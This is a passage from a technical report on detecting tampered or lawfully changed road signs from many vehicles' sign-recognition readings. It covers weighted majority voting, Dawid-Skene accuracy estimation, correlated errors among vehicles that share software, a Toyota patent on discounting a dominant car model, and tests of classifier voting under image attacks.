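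The aggregator can avoid most of these false alarms by checking the authority's records of lawful changes before it raises an alarm. The next table shows the effect of this check.

| Lawful changes the aggregator can look up | Unexplained lawful changes a day | Share of alarms that are substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.45 | 43% |
| 99.9% | 0.045 | 88% |

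Complete and prompt records therefore matter more here than additional vehicles. The order should state the exact sign, its position and the date it takes effect. If an entry only mentions "new signs on Station Road", a false plate on that road would also appear authorised.

Temporary signs at roadworks are harder to check, because they may stand for a single night and an emergency crew may put them up before anyone has registered the work. Some road operators publish work-zone data with the location, the start and end times, the closed lanes and any temporary speed limit. A 50 sign in a registered work zone needs no alarm if the data include that limit. If the sign is still there a week after the work ended, the crew may have forgotten it, and the operator would want to know.

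Where no registration exists, the vehicles' movements can provide separate evidence. *Lane Accurate Detection of Map Changes based on Low Cost Smartphone Data* (Jomrich, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) proposes detecting roadworks and similar changes using satellite positioning data from many vehicles. Vehicles shift sideways to avoid a closed lane. A temporary speed limit with no such shift deserves a closer look, though it may be genuine, since crews also work on verges.

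Nearby signs also help distinguish real changes from tampering. Suppose 95 percent of real work zones have a warning sign ahead of the temporary limit, while 5 percent of false limits do. A missing warning sign would multiply the odds of tampering by 19. For permanent changes, the aggregator can check whether the limit also changed for traffic in the opposite direction and at the next junction. A vandal would have to replace several plates to imitate a change like this.

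How people drive is another check on the fleet's reading. Esselborn, Misera and colleagues used recorded journeys to check whether yield signs on a map were correct, in *Map Attribute Validation using Historic Floating Car Data and Anomaly Detection Techniques*. If most drivers still slow down at a junction where the yield sign has disappeared, the rule may not have changed. This evidence is weaker for speed limits, because drivers often ignore them and some vehicles adjust their speed to the sign they have just read.

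An inspection confirms what the plate shows and can reveal stickers, dirt or unusual fittings, but it doesn't always establish whether the plate is lawful. A stolen official sign looks genuine, so an inspector who finds one firmly mounted may conclude that the inventory is wrong. The inspector also needs the traffic order for that location.

### Outdated records and automatic updates

TomTom calls the delay between a change on the road and its appearance on the map "reality to map". The longer the delay, the more lawful changes appear in the list of mismatches. With 45 lawful changes a day and a delay of 30 days, about 1,350 lawfully changed signs would differ from the map at any time, compared with the ten substituted signs.

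An outdated record can also hide tampering. Suppose an authority lowers a limit from 80 to 30, but the map still lists 80. If someone puts the old plate back, the vehicles' readings match the map again, so the server doesn't flag the sign. It might even classify the earlier readings of 30 as errors.

The aggregator should therefore store when and how someone last confirmed each entry. The patent application *High Definition Map Metadata for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes giving vehicles a confidence level for each map feature, based on other vehicles' observations. In KIT's research project *Automatic Verification of High Precision Maps for Highly Automated Driving*, a vehicle uses its own sensors to confirm the map or mark parts of it as invalid. Marking an entry as doubtful is safer than replacing it at once. But observations alone should not restore full confidence, because every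 vehicle that correctly reads a false plate would add to that confidence.

Fast updates carry the opposite risk, that a vandal's sign will be added to the map. HERE's *HD Live Map Part 3* describes a case in which several cars detected a second sign that a construction crew had added below an existing one to divert trucks. HERE detected the change, updated the map and began distributing it in under 24 hours. The company says most such work needs no human intervention. This sign was genuine, but a system that relied only on the cars' reports would have accepted a vandal's sign just as quickly.

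After such an update, the substituted 80 plate matches the map, so the alarm stops. The map also gives the wrong limit to vehicles that have never passed the sign, even those whose cameras would have missed the plate. When the authority puts the 30 plate back, the system flags the correct sign as a suspicious change. Forged reports could corrupt the record in the same way without anyone touching the sign.

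One safeguard is to keep the authority's record separate from the map that vehicles update, and never to overwrite one with the other. Vehicles can then update the map quickly as the road changes, while the comparison still uses the authority's record. The server should also keep earlier versions of each map entry so it can undo a false update and find out which vehicles received it.

If vehicles wait for confirmation, they continue to use the old limit after a lawful change. Whether a vehicle waits can therefore depend on the risk. It can slow down for a newly reported lower limit at once, since a false one mainly causes delay, although sudden braking on a fast road is also dangerous. If the report is of a higher limit or a missing stop sign, the vehicle should wait for the authority to confirm the change and can follow the more cautious rule until then.

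### How alerts reach road operators

Road operators already receive some information of this kind for maintenance. *Vehicle-Based Measurement of Signal Object Integrity* (Pohl, Tanriover and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the vehicle uses a map to find where a sign should appear in the camera image. One classifier judges whether the sign can still serve its purpose. A second can identify the problem, such as an obstruction, a bent plate, faded or missing markings, or additional markings, and estimate its severity. The vehicle sends the result and may attach a compressed image of that area.

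Road operators could use the confidence of several vehicles over time to decide which signs to repair first. The system starts from where a sign should be, so it can also report a missing one. The category for additional markings would cover stickers, whether or not someone attached them to mislead a classifier. But a clean false plate shows no damage, so the operator would learn about it only if the system also compared the sign's type with the record.

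Nexar's *Announcing change detection for road signs* presents a commercial service that compares images from dashboard cameras and lists the changes for road officials. The company says its cameras cover 130 million miles a month and that it sees changes hourly in dense areas such as Las Vegas and New York. The list can include damaged or missing signs and signs that weren't supposed to be there. RTC, a transport agency in the Las Vegas Valley, uses the service. The announcement gives no accuracy figures and does not mention deliberate tampering.

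An official who receives a list of changes must still decide which ones are lawful. An alert would be easier to act on if it included the expected and reported signs, the number of vehicles, the time of the first mismatch, an image and the result of the search for a work order. The report described in the 2022 patent application includes several of these items, and the authority verifies the sender before acting on it. The report also goes to the sign service, which may update its own entry. The service should wait for the authority's answer before making that update.

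## The assumption that every vehicle's classifier is equally accurate

Most of the calculations so far made the *equal-accuracy assumption* that all reporting vehicles have the same confusion matrix, and therefore the same error rates. Real fleets combine old and new cameras, software from several suppliers, and clean and dirty lenses, so the assumption is never quite true. It can cause false alarms and missed alterations, but an aggregator needs more information to do without it.

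### What the assumption simplifies

If every vehicle's classifier is equally accurate, the aggregator needs only one confusion matrix. For a classifier with 41 sign types, this matrix has 41 × 40, or 1,640, independent entries, because each row must sum to 1. Separate matrices for 1,000 vehicles would have 1.64 million. The aggregator can also count votes without weights, since no vehicle's reading is better evidence than another's. It can use the same alarm threshold on every road, because the threshold doesn't depend on which vehicles sent the reports.

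Equal accuracy is a separate assumption from *conditional independence*, which means that, for a sign in a given state, one vehicle's error does not change the probability of another's. Twenty vehicles that all misread the same 8 percent of signs are equally accurate, but their errors are completely dependent. A good camera and a poor one can err independently but at different rates.

However, differences in accuracy can look like dependence between errors. Suppose half the roads carry only vehicles that misread 1 percent of signs, and the other half only vehicles that misread 15 percent. The first vehicle on a random road has an 8 percent chance of making an error. If it makes one, the road probably carries the less accurate vehicles, and the chance that the next vehicle also makes an error rises to 14 percent. The errors seem to cluster, although they are independent on each road.

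### One alarm threshold for a mixed fleet

Suppose half of a fleet misreads 1 percent of intact signs and the other half misreads 15 percent, so the pooled error rate is 8 percent. The aggregator raises an alarm when at least five of 20 reports on a sign are wrong. If every vehicle had the pooled error rate, the aggregator would raise false alarms at about 1.8 percent of intact signs. But if all 20 vehicles come from the less accurate half, as they might on a road to a depot whose trucks have older cameras, the false alarm rate is about 17 percent.

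A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but widens the relative gap between the expected and actual rates. At the pooled rate, a threshold of eight errors would produce one false alarm in about 11,000 sets of reports. The weaker vehicles would cause one in about 170, or 68 times as many.

The same threshold can also miss an alteration. If all 20 vehicles come from the stronger half, and stickers on a sign raise their error rate from 1 to 15 percent, the number of wrong reports reaches the threshold of five only 17 percent of the time, so the alarm misses the alteration 83 percent of the time. An error rate of 15 percent is normal on the truck road but 15 times the normal rate on this one, so no single threshold suits both roads.

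| Vehicles on the road | Errors at intact signs | False alarms, threshold of 5 | Threshold for about 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half only | 1% | about 1 in 700,000 | 2 |
| Random mix | 8% | 1.8% | 5 |
| Weaker half only | 15% | 17% | 7 |

With a threshold of two errors, the aggregator would detect the stickers 82 percent of the time instead of 17 percent on the road used by the vehicles with more accurate classifiers. The false-alarm rate there would be about the rate originally accepted.

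A likelihood ratio has the same problem. If a perturbation makes every vehicle misread a sign 60 percent of the time, a wrong reading from a stronger vehicle should multiply the odds of tampering by 0.60/0.01, or 60, and one from a weaker vehicle by 4. The pooled rate gives 7.5 for both, which is far too low for the stronger half of the vehicles and nearly twice the correct value for the weaker half.

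### How much each vote should count

If the aggregator knows each vehicle's accuracy, it can give better readings more weight. Suppose a sign is either a 30 or an 80, both equally likely beforehand. Vehicle $i$ reads either type correctly with probability $p_i$, and errors are independent. Let $A$ be the vehicles that read 80 and $B$ those that read 30. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{reports}\mid 80)}{P(\text{reports}\mid 30)}=\prod_{i\in A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\times\prod_{j\in B}\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

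The sign is more likely to be an 80 if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a comparison of two sums:

$$\sum_{i\in A}w_i>\sum_{j\in B}w_j,\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This rule always picks the more probable type, so no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) examined how well the rule works in practice.

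A vehicle that is right 99 percent of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one that is right 85 percent of the time gets 1.7. One stronger vehicle therefore outweighs two weaker ones but not three. If one stronger and two weaker vehicles report, an unweighted majority is right 97.5 percent of the time, less often than the stronger vehicle alone. The weighted vote follows the stronger vehicle, so it is right 99 percent of the time. A vehicle that guesses gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), which restates the result, notes that a consistently wrong source is still useful because one can predict the opposite.

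When one error is worse than another, the aggregator should change its threshold but not the weights. If mistaking a 30 for an 80 is ten times as bad as the reverse, it should choose 80 only when the total for 80 exceeds the total for 30 by more than ln 10, or about 2.3. A single reading of 80 is then enough only if it comes from a vehicle with a stronger classifier.

With many sign types, agreement on a wrong type becomes less likely, so weaker vehicles count for more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, describe a model in which a vehicle's errors would spread evenly over all $K-1$ wrong types. The weight then becomes

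$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i(K-1)}{1-p_i}$$

For 41 types, the weights are 8.3 and 5.4, so two weaker vehicles that agree now outweigh one stronger vehicle.

A single weight per vehicle isn't enough, because real errors don't spread evenly across sign types. In the confusion matrix from the first section, a reading of 80 favours an 80 sign over a stop sign by ln(0.95/0.025), or 3.6, but over a 30 sign by only ln(0.95/0.04), or 3.2. For each candidate type, the aggregator has to add the logarithms of the matrix entries for the vehicles' readings to the logarithm of how common that type is, then pick the type with the highest total. If some mistakes are also worse than others, it picks the type with the lowest expected loss.

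These weights are hard to estimate for the most accurate vehicles because they make so few errors. A vehicle with a 1 percent error rate has a 60 percent chance of reading 50 signs without a mistake. If it does, its estimated accuracy is 100 percent and its weight is infinite, so its reading would outweigh those of the rest of the fleet combined. Adding one imaginary correct reading and one imaginary error to its record gives a finite weight of ln 51, or about 3.9.

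For sources with few checked readings, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight $\hat p_i-\tfrac12$, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of those readings that source $i$ got right. This weight is always finite, but a source with a perfect record gets a weight of only 0.50, compared with 0.35 for one that was right 85 percent of the time, so the vote can't make full use of an excellent vehicle.

Berend and Kontorovich also give a condition under which estimated logarithmic weights are reliable. It requires about 45,000 checked readings from the stronger half and about 3,000 from the weaker one for both halves' weights to be within 0.5 of their true values with 95 percent confidence. The condition is very conservative, since with 5,000 readings the stronger half would make about 50 errors and its estimated weight would typically be off by only about 0.14. But a single vehicle would rarely pass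 enough inspected signs for such an estimate, so estimating accuracy for whole software groups is more realistic.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the true signs

The aggregator can also estimate accuracy from signs that nobody has inspected. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and the true one is unavailable. Applied to road signs, it works as follows:

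1. Guess each sign's type, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each vehicle's confusion matrix by comparing its readings with the guessed types.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each possible type for each sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, with the probabilities in place of the guesses.

Let $q_{jk}$ be the current probability that sign $j$ is of type $k$, $r_{ij}$ vehicle $i$'s reading of it, and $\pi_k$ the share of signs of type $k$. Steps 2 and 3 are then

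$$c_i(k,r)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,r_{ij}=r}q_{jk}}{\sum_j q_{jk}},\qquad q_{jk}\propto\pi_k\prod_i c_i(k,r_{ij})$$

where $c_i(k,r)$ is the probability that vehicle $i$ reads type $k$ as type $r$, and the sums cover only the signs that the vehicle passed.

Suppose vehicles A, B and C all pass the same 80 speed limit signs, half with a limit of 30 and half with a limit of 80, and each vehicle reads both types equally well. All three agree on 43 signs. A disagrees with the other two on 7 signs, B on 15 and C on 15. A majority vote counts A as wrong on all 7 signs where it disagrees with the others. The table shows how the estimates change.

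| Stage | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Probability that A is right when it disagrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 91.3% | 81.3% | 36% |
| After 1 round | 90.8% | 77.9% | 44% |
| After 2 rounds | 91.3% | 76.9% | 48% |
| After 3 rounds | 91.8% | 76.6% | 51% |
| Settled | 95% | 75% | 68% |

B and C often disagree with each other, so both must make many errors, and some of those errors will coincide. A is therefore more credible when it contradicts them. After three rounds, the method favours A's reading on the 7 signs. The estimates take a few dozen rounds to settle, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of their algorithm as "slow but sure".

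Zhang and colleagues propose a better starting point that uses only how often each pair of sources agrees. With two equally common types, it is

$$p_A=\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{N_{AB}N_{AC}}{N_{BC}}},\qquad N_{AB}=\frac12\left(\text{share of signs on which A and B agree}-\frac12\right)$$

A agrees with each of B and C on 72.5 percent of the signs, while B and C agree with each other on 62.5 percent. The formula directly gives accuracies of 95 percent for A and 75 percent for both B and C. Real data are noisier, so the repeated steps still help refine the estimate.

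Zhang and colleagues compared the method with majority voting on five sets of labels from human workers, and it made fewer errors on all five. The error rate fell from 24.07 to 11.11 percent for bird species and from 19.58 to 16.66 percent for dog breeds. These results suggest that the method is worth the effort, although none of the tests involved vehicles.

### Conditions for the Dawid-Skene method

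The method needs many signs that several vehicles have passed. Rare types are the hardest, because a vehicle's readings of common signs provide little information about how it reads rare ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared error in one row of a vehicle's matrix shrinks no faster than $1/(\pi_i w_l n)$, where $n$ is the number of signs, $\pi_i$ is the share that the vehicle reads, and $w_l$ is the share that belong to that row's type. If a vehicle has read 1,000 signs and 0.5 percent of them are of one type, the row for that type is estimated from about five readings.

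Most sources also have to be competent. The agreements in the example would be just as likely if A were right 5 percent of the time, B and C were right 25 percent of the time, and every sign were the opposite type. Zhang and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that, on average within each of three groups, sources are more likely to report the right type than any particular wrong one. This assumption allows for some inaccurate vehicles, but not for a perturbation that misleads most of the fleet.

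The third condition is conditional independence. If B and C shared the same software, they might agree because they make the same errors, and the method would overestimate the accuracy of both.

With only two sources, the method cannot estimate each source's accuracy separately, because their agreement gives it only one number. A set of verified answers can solve this problem. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine two language-model classifiers of code comments, starting it from 400 labels that people had checked. If a road has vehicles from only two software groups, inspected signs could serve the same purpose.

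### One matrix for the fleet or one for each vehicle

*TrueLabel + Confusions* (Liu and Wang, 2012) tested the equal-accuracy assumption with human judges of web search results rather than vehicles. It compared three models, the first of which gave all judges the same confusion matrix. The second, the Dawid-Skene model, gave each judge a separate matrix. The third also gave each judge a matrix but pulled the matrices towards a common starting assumption, with a weaker pull on judges who had rated more items.

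In simulations with three judges of different abilities, the shared matrix did worst. Even with 3,000 items, it did not recover the true frequency of each rating. Separate matrices worked best when data were plentiful but got worse quickly with fewer items, because the model fitted chance errors as if they were the judges' consistent tendencies. The compromise stayed above 90 percent accuracy from 3,000 items down to five.

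On 6,008 real ratings from 148 judges, a plain majority vote did almost as well as the compromise when neither used earlier data. Liu and Wang suggest this was because the judges were well trained and knew the company was checking their work. Assuming equal accuracy may therefore do little harm when the sources are uniformly good. The compromise did clearly better once it could use what it had learned about each judge from earlier items. An aggregator that receives reports every day could learn about each vehicle in the same way.

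For road signs, the obvious compromise is one matrix per software group. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes similar models for human workers. One model sorts workers into a fixed number of clusters with similar matrices, and another lets each worker's matrix differ somewhat from the cluster's. Vehicles could be clustered directly by software version, but an aggregator may not receive that information, as SENSORIS's format shows. Toyota has proposed weighting reports by make and model, which is a rough substitute.

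### Tampered signs and calibration

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid-Skene model assumes a source's answer depends on an item only through the item's true label. Under this assumption, every stop sign is equally easy for a given vehicle to read. A perturbation violates the assumption because it changes some classifiers' readings without changing the sign's true label.

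If the affected vehicles are in the majority, the method may conclude that the sign really is an 80 limit and count the correct readings as errors. If they are in the minority, it attributes the misreadings to their classifier in general and raises the expected rate of misreading stop signs as 80, so further tampering of the same kind looks more normal.

The size of this effect depends on how many intact signs the estimate includes. Suppose one software group misreads intact stop signs as a speed limit of 80 in 0.5 percent of cases, and perturbed ones in 80 percent. The group submits 40 reports on each stop sign.

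| Stop signs in the estimate, one of them perturbed | Estimated rate of misreading "stop" as 80 | Factor by which one reading of 80 multiplies the odds of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None perturbed | 0.5% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 0.58% | 138 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 9.5 |

One perturbed sign barely changes a national estimate, but it can shift a local one enough to mask most of the evidence of tampering. The simplest precaution is to leave a sign's own reports out of the estimate used to test it. The aggregator should also exclude signs with unresolved alarms.

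Measuring error rates on signs that an inspector has verified avoids most of this contamination. Crowdsourcing companies similarly mix questions with known answers into people's work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of such questions should equal the square root of the number of answers a person gives. A software group that sends one million readings would therefore need 1,000 checked readings. At a 1 percent error rate, about ten of them would be wrong, which is enough for only a rough estimate of that rate.

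Twenty-five inspected signs could supply a thousand readings within a day, at 40 reports each, but the estimate would then depend heavily on the condition of those signs, so it is better to check fewer readings at more signs. Liu and Wang's company chose difficult items to reveal differences between judges. Choosing difficult signs would make vehicles look less accurate than they are, while choosing clean, recently installed signs would make them look more accurate and cause false alarms at other signs. A random sample of signs avoids both problems.

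An inspection is also valid only for a limited time. If someone swaps a plate after the inspector leaves, every vehicle that reads the new plate correctly appears to be wrong. When all software groups suddenly seem to become less accurate at one calibration sign, the aggregator should flag the sign as possibly changed.

### How accuracy changes within one vehicle

Even a perfect estimate of a vehicle's accuracy goes out of date, because its readings improve as it approaches a sign and depend on which signs it passes. Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows*, tested many classifiers on images of German, Belgian and Italian signs. The best accuracy on single images was 100 percent for the German set, 99.72 percent for the Belgian and 96.03 percent for the Italian. When two or three images of the same sign were combined, the best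 accuracy was 100 percent on all three sets.

In follow-up experiments, the same group at the University of Florence simulated 13 kinds of camera failure in these images, with 103 settings in total. Some were faults in the camera, such as dead pixels, and others were rain, dirt or ice on the lens. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the most robust of three classifiers lost, from the mildest to the most severe setting.

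| Simulated failure | Belgian signs | Italian signs |
|---|---|---|
| Condensation on the lens | 0.2–0.9 | 0.5–2.9 |
| Dirt on the lens | 0–1.9 | 0.1–11.6 |
| Rain on the lens | 0.6–13.3 | 2.2–17.0 |
| Cracked lens | 1.6–53.2 | 10.8–35.4 |
| Image too dark or too bright | 0.2–67.3 | 1.9–60.1 |
| Failed noise reduction | 0.2–77.0 | 5.7–64.4 |

These are older results from single images with artificial damage, and a person couldn't read the signs at the most severe brightness settings either. The results show that the condition of the camera can matter much more than the choice of classifier, but not how often such failures occur on the road. A drop from 95 to 60 percent accuracy, about what the worst cracked lens caused on the Italian signs, lowers a vehicle's weight in a vote between two types from 2.9 to 0.4.

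The ranking of the classifiers also changed. AlexNet was the least accurate of the three on undamaged German and Italian images, but the most accurate with rain, ice or a cracked lens. A fixed weight for each software group could therefore favour a less accurate group in the rain.

The aggregator can find a damaged camera by comparing one vehicle's reports across many signs. A vehicle whose accuracy has fallen to 60 percent makes about eight errors at 20 intact signs, while one with 95 percent accuracy makes about one. Flagging vehicles with five or more errors would catch the vehicle with the damaged camera 95 percent of the time and wrongly flag the undamaged one 0.3 percent of the time. This check requires a stable identifier for each vehicle, which an aggregator might not keep for privacy reasons.

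*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* gives more recent figures on weather and darkness. Its improved system outscored the ordinary detector by 13.2 points on highways and by about 24 points at night and in rain. If half a fleet ran one system and half ran the other, the equal-accuracy assumption would be least accurate in bad conditions. The figures are only a rough guide, because the ordinary detector's scores for the four driving conditions average 59, yet the preprint gives its overall score as 70.2.

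Software updates can change the accuracy of a whole group within days. Retraining alone can have a large effect. The Florence researchers made their classifiers much more robust by adding damaged images to the training data. An aggregator should treat each new version as a new software group, starting with the old version's matrix and giving it less weight as new readings arrive.

### Detecting tampering without equal accuracy

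Several methods can do without the assumption, but each needs other information.

| Method | What the aggregator needs instead of equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unweighted vote on the sign type | Vehicles that are right well over half the time on average |
| Weighted vote or likelihood ratio | Each report's software group and a current matrix for that group |
| Dawid-Skene method | Identifiers that link reports from the same source, and many shared signs |
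| Comparison with the sign's own history | A stable mix of vehicles and conditions |
| Comparison with a reference record | A correct record and a minimum accuracy for the vehicles |

When reports lack a software version, the easiest option is to compare a sign's new reports with its past ones. If vehicles misread a sign 15 percent of the time, a month of reports at 40 a day lets the aggregator estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points and set the threshold from it. The estimate also accounts for shade, a poor viewing angle and other local difficulties. But if a bus company with older cameras starts a route past a sign that only more accurate vehicles had passed before, the error rate may jump as it would if someone had altered the sign, and the aggregator needs reports grouped by software version to tell the two cases apart.

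An aggregator without this information could set every threshold for the weakest vehicles, but it would then miss many alterations. In the mixed-fleet example, the threshold would be seven errors, and the stickers that raise the stronger vehicles' error rate to 15 percent would cause an alarm only about 2 percent of the time.

Differences in accuracy matter much less for detecting a substitution. In the previous section's example, five readings of 80 in a row were enough to show that a plate differed from the record. If all the readings came from the weaker vehicles, and whenever they misread a 30 sign they read it as 80, it would take eight in a row to be equally certain.

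## Errors shared by vehicles that run the same software

If every vehicle in a fleet ran the same software on the same kind of camera, the assumption that all vehicles are equally accurate would be nearly true. But they would probably misread the same signs, so their errors would not be independent. In a mixed fleet, vehicles are less likely to make the same mistake, but their error rates differ.

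Shared errors can cause many false alarms. Suppose a fleet with one classifier misreads 5 percent of intact signs. If the errors were independent, five vehicles in a row would misread the same intact sign about three times in 10 million. Suppose instead that the classifier always misreads 1 percent of signs, perhaps because of an unusual typeface, and misreads each of the others about 4 percent of the time. The overall error rate is still about 5 percent, but five wrong readings in a row occur at about 1 percent of signs. In a network of one million signs, that is about 10,000 false alarms, and requiring more wrong readings in a row would not prevent most of them.

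### The effective number of reports

The correlation *r* between two vehicles' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the vehicles always misread the same signs. If both vehicles have error rate *e* and one has misread a sign, the other misreads it with probability *e* + *r*(1 − *e*). With an error rate of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.3, that probability is 33.5 percent.

Correlation makes the share of correct reports less predictable. If each of $n$ vehicles is right with probability $p$, and $r$ is the average correlation over all pairs, the variance of that share is

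$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

Independent reports would have the same variance if there were only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

of them. This is the effective number of reports. For 100 vehicles with a correlation of 0.3, it is 100/30.7, or about 3.

| Vehicles | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 3.3 |

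The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many vehicles report. Adding different software helps much more than adding vehicles. If the 100 vehicles belong to five equal software groups, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups, the effective number rises from 3.3 to 15. A correlation of only 0.1 between groups reduces it to 6.8.

The variance formula is exact if all vehicles are equally accurate. Using it to predict how often a majority vote is right requires further assumptions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which applies the formula to groups of language models, assumes that the voters are interchangeable and that the number of correct votes roughly follows a normal distribution. The normal approximation can fail badly when whole groups of voters err together.

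Suppose each of 100 vehicles misreads 5 percent of signs, and the correlation between any two vehicles' errors is 0.3. The normal approximation then predicts that the majority will be wrong at one sign in 10,000, but the actual rate can be much higher or lower. If all vehicles give the same reading, right or wrong, at 30 percent of signs and err independently at the rest, the majority is wrong at 1.5 percent of signs. If instead about 15 percent of signs are difficult, and each vehicle independently misreads a third of those and none of the rest, the majority is wrong at about one sign in 30,000. A fleet whose vehicles all run the same classifier is probably closer to the first case, so the approximation would underestimate its error rate.

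### Condorcet's theorem with correlated votes

Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a large group of independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is usually right. This does not hold in general when votes are correlated. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives two counterexamples. In the first, all voters receive the same signal, so the majority is right exactly as often as a single voter. In the second, the signals all have the same reliability, which is set by chance. If that reliability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 100 percent, each voter is right 60 percent of the time on average, but the majority is right less than 62.5 percent of the time, however large the group. If the votes were independent and each voter were right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 25 voters would be right 84.6 percent of the time.

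Voting can still help when errors are correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a 1992 result by Ladha that gives conditions under which the majority still does better than the average voter. Negative correlation between groups can help, because one group then tends to be right where another is wrong. According to the review, the same pairwise correlations can also produce very different majority accuracies, as in the two fleets above. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that adding highly correlated voters has little value.

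Another common model has an opinion leader who influences the voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this influence into correlations. Shared software has a similar influence on the vehicles in a fleet. In a simple version of the model, each vehicle independently adopts the software's usual reading of a sign with probability *c* and otherwise makes its own reading, which is as accurate as the shared one. The correlation between two vehicles' readings is then *c*², so a correlation of 0.3 means that each vehicle adopts the shared reading about 55 percent of the time.

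### Toyota's rule for overruling a majority

Toyota's patent application US 2019/0303693, granted as US 10,762,363, proposes a way to stop a popular car model from dominating the vote. Watanabe (2019), in *Road Sign Recognition for Connected Vehicles*, has nearby vehicles exchange readings by radio, typically over 300 to 500 metres, and each vehicle then acts as its own aggregator:

1. The vehicle reads the signs in its camera images and broadcasts the readings with its make and model.
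2. It receives the same information from other vehicles.
3. It looks up a weight for each make and model in a database. The weight reflects the quality of the sensors and how well their mounting suits sign reading.
4. It checks for a cluster, for example a single make and model that accounts for more than half of the reporting vehicles. If it finds one, it cuts the weight of those vehicles, for example by 90 percent.
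5. It adds up the weights for each reading and accepts the one with the highest total.

In Watanabe's example, eight vehicles read 60 mph and six read 80 mph, and the system accepts 80 because the six generally have better cameras. Each vehicle also gives less weight to others of its own make and model, since they would probably repeat its mistake. Watanabe writes that research showed better results with a lower weight for clusters, but the application contains no test data.

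Two illustrative cases show the effect of the cut in weight. All vehicles start with a weight of 1. In the first case, stickers on a speed limit 30 sign mislead one popular model. Eight vehicles of that model read 80, while six vehicles of three other models, two of each, read 30. The eight make up 57 percent of the vehicles, so their weight falls to 0.1 each. The totals are then 0.8 for 80 and 6 for 30, so the system corrects the shared error.

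In the second case, nine vehicles of the popular model correctly read an intact 80 sign, and one vehicle of another model reads 30 because its lens is dirty. The nine correct readings now count for 0.9 in total and the wrong one for 1, so the system accepts 30. With this mix of vehicles, the system always accepts the reading from the one vehicle of the other model, so the nine add nothing to its accuracy.

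The 90 percent cut is too large for small clusters and too small for big ones. Nine vehicles count as 0.9 of a vehicle, although even perfectly correlated vehicles provide as much evidence as one. A hundred vehicles count as ten, but at a correlation of 0.3 their effective number is about 3.3. At that correlation, the cut is right only for a cluster of 31.

The threshold can also make a reading lose because one more vehicle reports it. Suppose seven vehicles of the popular model and one other vehicle read 80, and six others read 30. The popular model makes up exactly half of the fourteen vehicles, so there is no cluster and 80 wins by eight to six. If another vehicle of the popular model arrives and also reads 80, the model makes up more than half, the cut applies, and 80 loses by 1.8 to 6.

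The granted patent, *Road sign recognition for connected vehicles*, has a broader first claim. It covers accepting one set of vehicles' reading at least partly because the other set includes more than a threshold number of vehicles of one make and model. The claim does not specify the threshold or the cut in weight.

Make and model are only a rough guide to shared software. An update can give two cars of the same model different classifiers, and two brands may buy the same recognition system. The method also discards the disagreement between models, which a tamper detector would need.

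### Three classifiers voting under attack

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* tested whether different classifiers avoid each other's errors. "N-version" refers to an older engineering practice of running several independently built programs and comparing their outputs. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba trained three neural networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same images. They used two datasets, the German GTSRB, with 43 sign types, and ArTS, with 24. All three networks classified each test image, so the study compares classifiers on the same image and does not test readings from many vehicles.

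The researchers compared a majority vote with several other rules. Their weighted vote gives more influence to networks that make fewer dangerous errors. A soft vote adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each type, and a weighted soft vote first multiplies those probabilities by the safety weights. The researchers also tried weights from the language model GPT-4o.

The attacks altered image files rather than physical signs. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes the image in one step and had little effect. On the German signs, its weaker version lowered the accuracy of the single networks by at most 1.3 percentage points and that of the majority vote by 0.2. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) changes the image in many small steps, ten in this study, and lowered accuracy far more. The table gives accuracy in percent under the weaker version of PGD.

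| Classifier or vote | GTSRB, unaltered | GTSRB, PGD | ArTS, unaltered | ArTS, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28 | 46.90 | 98.55 | 82.11 |
| VGG16 | 97.34 | 56.77 | 99.56 | 90.24 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16 | 55.47 | 99.39 | 92.14 |
| Majority vote | 97.89 | 61.74 | 99.57 | 90.98 |
| Weighted vote | 98.16 | 60.74 | 99.39 | 91.69 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35 | 62.20 | 99.65 | 93.07 |

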